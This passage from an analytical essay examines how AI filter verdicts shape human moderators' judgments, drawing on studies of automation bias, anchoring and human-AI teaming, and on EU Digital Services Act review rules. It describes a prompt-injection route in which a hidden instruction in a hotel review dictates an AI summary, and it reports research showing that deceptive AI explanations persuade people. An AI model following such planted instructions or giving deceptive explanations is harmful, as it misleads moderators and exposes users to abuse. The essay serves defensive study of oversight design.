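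Changing the model family achieved little, so the second filter should probably receive a different input, such as a picture of the page instead of the stored text. The measured correlations come from models that received the same input, so they may overstate the overlap between two filters with different inputs, which nobody seems to have measured.

A platform can measure how often moderators miss posts that fooled the filter, the hardest term in the joint miss rate to observe, by planting test posts with known answers in their queues. The test posts have to be harmful ones that the filter passed and someone later identified. If the platform plants ordinary violations instead, it will measure the moderators' 20% miss rate in the example, not the 56% miss rate on posts that fooled the filter.

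With 100 test items, the estimate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, enough to tell those two rates apart. The platform would have to replace the test items regularly because moderators may learn to recognise them. The tests also contain only tricks that the platform already knows about, so it has to find new ones through random samples, user reports or disagreements between filters.

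## How an AI verdict changes a human reviewer's judgment

A filter and a moderator make some of the same mistakes even when each judges a post alone. Their mistakes become more alike if the moderator sees the filter's verdict first. Some review tools work in this order. Park and colleagues describe one, TrustLab's ModerateAI, in which AI flags potential problems and moderators verify its decisions.

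Suppose a moderator who works alone misses a share h of harmful posts, whether or not the filter caught them. Now the screen shows the filter's verdict, and the moderator copies it without checking in a share a of cases. On posts that fooled the filter, the moderator's miss rate becomes

h′ = a + (1 − a)h

If h is 20% and a is 30%, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%. Of the 1,000 posts that the filter missed in the earlier example, 440 would get past the moderator instead of 200.

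The platform might not notice, because copying the filter's verdict helps moderators whenever the filter is right. On the 9,000 harmful posts that the filter caught, their miss rate falls from 20% to 14%. Their overall miss rate falls from 20% to 17%, so they look more accurate even though more than twice as many harmful posts get past both the filter and the moderators.

### Accepting a wrong verdict

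Automation bias means accepting a machine's verdict without enough independent checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine failed to flag. A tricked filter causes the second kind of error.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Participants caught 82% of the typing mistakes and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be found only by applying the definitions in the instructions, the type most like a misapplied content policy.

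Automation bias doesn't explain all of those misses. Participants evidently found the definitions hard whether the AI was right or wrong, since only 21% accepted the AI's figure on one table where it was correct for a technical reason. There was also no comparison group that did the task without AI suggestions.

Comparing randomly assigned groups gives better evidence of bias. When participants had to correct any figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. They let more errors through, but their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A moderator who has to write a justification only when overruling the filter has the same reason to agree with it.

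People who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier let more errors through. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI got the first three figures right or wrong, so a few visible mistakes by a filter may not make moderators more careful.

### Anchoring on a label or a score

Anchoring occurs when a first answer pulls people's later judgments toward it, even when they think about the case themselves. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 people who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination.

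When five people chose labels without seeing GPT-4's proposals, a majority of them chose 40% of the labels it had proposed. When they could see the proposals, a majority chose 81–87% of them. All five chose 8% of the proposed labels without seeing the proposals, and 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance.

The five people agreed partly because they had all seen the same suggestion, so their agreement is weaker evidence that their labels were correct. GPT-4 also scored higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, with an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone. A platform would overestimate its filter in the same way if it tested the filter against decisions by moderators who had seen the filter's verdict.

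The participants weren't obviously rushing. Those who saw suggestions took longer, partly because they had an extra question to answer. They also felt more confident. The themes were open to interpretation, so the study can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse.

An experiment on hateful posts found much less influence. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators agreed with each other about as often with hints from a model (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement) as without them (0.57). The hints covered the text and the picture separately, while the annotators judged the combination, so the hints didn't give them the answer. The comparison also didn't measure how often annotators agreed with the model.

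Scores can influence people too. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each judged ten personal statements alongside scores from a fictitious AI lie detector. The scores and the participants' answers used the same scale, a slider from −50 (confident that the statement was a lie) to 50 (confident that it was true). The AI was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

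The researchers measured how well each group's answers ranked truths above lies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.76 for the group with the accurate AI and 0.57 for the other group. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so the AI's scores must have affected people's answers.

### Rejecting a correct accusation

However, people who saw the accurate AI's answers scored much lower than the 0.90 the AI would have scored alone.

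Participants were especially reluctant to accept the AI's verdict that a statement was a lie. When the AI labeled a statement a lie, their answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's score, compared with 5 points closer to "lie" when it labeled a statement true. The gap also grew with the AI's confidence.

Some of that growth occurs because a score near either end of the slider leaves people room to move only toward the middle. That limit is the same at both ends, so it can't explain why people resisted accusations more. General caution can't explain the drop from 0.90 to 0.76 either, because moving every answer halfway to the middle wouldn't change the ranking.

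Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies, and participants who thought they were better than the AI departed further from its scores. The researchers also point to truth-default theory and the social cost of calling someone a liar, which are plausible explanations but untested here. In an earlier experiment they cite, a classifier was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

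This result probably applies to some kinds of rule enforcement but not others. A moderator can check a slur against the policy without deciding whether anyone is dishonest, and looking for violations is the moderator's job. When a violation depends on hidden intent, the task is much closer to lie detection, and a moderator could wrongly overrule a filter that had correctly flagged a fake review or a user's false claim to be teaching history.

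The most direct test with working moderators found neither problem. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. Moderators saw a third of the posts without help, a third with the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with highlighted words tagged by their role in the abuse. In each set, 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% were violations paired with a wrong explanation.

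Neither kind of help significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the posts with wrong labels or explanations, so they showed no clear sign of following wrong accusations or rejecting correct ones. A smaller effect could still exist, and the answer key came from crowd workers, who may know the policy less well than the moderators.

### Why the results differ

Experience with the task is probably one reason why some studies find automation bias and others don't. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while most of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. Experts may be better at spotting errors, or may have more reason to care about the result. Studies of online workers may therefore overstate how often moderators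 copy a filter's verdict, though a moderator with a few seconds per post may not behave like an expert in an experiment.

Participants in Loconte and colleagues' study resisted AI verdicts of "lie" much more than verdicts of "true". If moderators are similarly reluctant to accuse, they will question a filter's "harmful" verdicts more than its "harmless" ones. That would help attackers, because evading a filter means getting a false "harmless" verdict.

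An AI's high confidence doesn't always put people off. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. People may accept that a machine can look up facts better than they can but doubt that it can recognise a liar.

### When a team beats the better of the two

A platform could leave decisions to whichever reviewer is more accurate, so a team is worth having only if it beats that reviewer. On average, it doesn't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons, mostly with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, of which 171 had also tested the AI alone. The table shows how the teams did, in standard deviations:

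| | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 analysis | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026 analysis | +0.53 | −0.35 |

If both sets of results follow bell curves of the same width, a difference of −0.35 means a random team result beats a random result from the better reviewer about 40% of the time.

The average combines two opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams beat the better of the two working alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. People who know more than the AI can apparently tell when to ignore it, while people who know less often overrule it when it is right.

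These experiments mostly measured ordinary performance, so they don't show what a person adds when someone has deliberately tricked the AI. They also varied widely. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but the researchers warn that this is a correlation.

A team at Google DeepMind tested one such division directly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. The researchers then used the people's answers only for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. If s is the share that goes to people,

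gain = s × (people's accuracy on that share − AI's accuracy on that share)

which gives 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points, and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The people never saw the AI's answers, so its errors couldn't influence theirs.

This AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, unlike that of some models described earlier. But sending posts to human reviewers only when the filter is unsure does not help with a disguised post that the filter confidently passes.

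### How a trick on the model reaches the person

Suppose a user reports one of the hotel reviews in which coloured words spell out abuse. Most people can read the message, but the text filter can't detect it, and the moderator sees the filter's output first.

A wrong label may be enough to mislead the moderator. By the formula above, a moderator who would miss 20% of such reviews alone but copies half of the filter's verdicts would miss 60%. A false summary could do more damage, because a moderator who reads only "a guest praises the pool and the breakfast" never sees the coloured words, even though they could read them. If the model follows an instruction hidden in the review, the attacker could even dictate the summary.

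An explanation can mislead even a moderator who looks at the original, by offering an innocent reading of it. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how persuasive such explanations are. The 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating.

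A wrong AI verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected. Those who said they knew more about the subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a misleading explanation.

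Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing for false headlines, so a careful reader has some defence. But the explanations came from GPT-3, which is several generations old, and newer models probably write better ones. There is less evidence on moderation itself. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment suggesting that wrong explanations can change crowd workers' minds about whether a post is hateful, but the Snapchat moderators didn't clearly have this problem.

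In the hotel example, the disguise fools only the filter, but the filter's output then misleads the moderator because the platform chose to display it.

### Ways to show a case

Jain and colleagues compared several displays on the 280 difficult sentences, with a separate group of people for each. Individual accuracy depended on whether the AI's own answer was right:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
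|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. A platform that tested this display on ordinary posts might be pleased with it, but the results for wrong verdicts are the ones that matter when a trick has fooled the filter.

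Showing people quotations as evidence, without the AI's verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With quotations, the combined system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. In a later round, when people had more practice, quotations no longer helped, and the full display with a confidence score made people less accurate than when they worked alone.

The equivalent in moderation is to highlight suspicious words. Tagged words in the Snapchat experiment saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of their time, which is about 370 hours per million posts. However, those tags also named the type of abuse, so they implied a verdict. The main drawback of highlighting is that it depends on what the model detects. The model may highlight nothing in a disguised post, and the moderator may take that as a sign that the post is harmless.

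The platform can use the filter's score to choose posts for review but hide the score from the moderator. This keeps the moderator's judgment largely independent of the filter's, but the moderator gets no help when the filter is right. If only suspicious posts reach a queue, the moderator can also infer that the filter found them suspicious.

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a video-labelling system in which the model can never form a majority on its own when two reviewers label an item. That rule is more useful if the human reviewers answer before they see the model's label.

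Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI if they had to make their own decision first. But Danry and colleagues' participants also answered first, and wrong verdicts still changed their minds. The platform should therefore keep the moderator's first answer and send disagreements with the AI to another person, instead of only asking the same moderator to reconsider. This requires extra time on every post and a third judgment on each disagreement.

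In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against source documents. Those who also saw an AI explanation relied on the AI more and detected fewer of its errors than those who had only the document. This suggests that moderators should see the original post, not just an AI summary of it. They would then have more to read or watch, and would see disturbing material that a summary alone would have spared them. A hurried moderator may also not look at both.

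### What EU law requires of human review

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide users' complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. This applies only to complaints, so a filter can still make the original decision by itself. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 14 also requires platforms to describe in their terms how they use algorithms and human review.

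The DSA doesn't clearly say whether a person must look at every complaint. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that it doesn't require this. They read "supervision" as allowing people a higher-level role, and note that an accompanying recital says humans must be able to review complaint-handling systems, rather than individual complaints. They concede that individual review might seem the more natural reading.

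They also think that individual review would work badly, because overworked moderators would mostly approve what the software had decided. A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose a reviewer would reverse 80% of wrong removals if they examined each case carefully, but they copy the software's verdict in 70% of cases. That reviewer reverses only 24% of wrong removals (0.3 × 0.8), even though a person has looked at every complaint.

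Griffin and Stallman would instead have well-paid experts examine representative samples of decisions and use what they learn to improve the system. People who lose an account would get a fuller review and, in most cases, a person to talk to. Sampling would reveal systematic errors more reliably than quick checks. But a user whose wrongly removed post isn't in the sample would get no help unless the platform also corrected similar past decisions.

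Their claim that reviewing every contested decision is impractical seems too strong for EU complaints. Facebook received about 4.2 million complaints there in the first half of 2025. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 350,000 hours, or roughly 390 people working 900 hours each over the six months. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderation workforce at 15,000. Languages, training and difficult cases would raise the number of reviewers needed, but the obstacle to reviewing each complaint carefully appears to be cost more than feasibility.

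Facebook reverses many removals on appeal, so its process evidently does more than confirm the original decisions. Those reversals don't show how much human reviewers contributed, since software can also reverse a decision. A platform could test whether the original verdict influences reviewers by hiding it from them in a random sample of appeals. If they reverse more decisions when they can't see the verdict, it has been influencing them, and independent experts could then check which of the extra reversals were correct.
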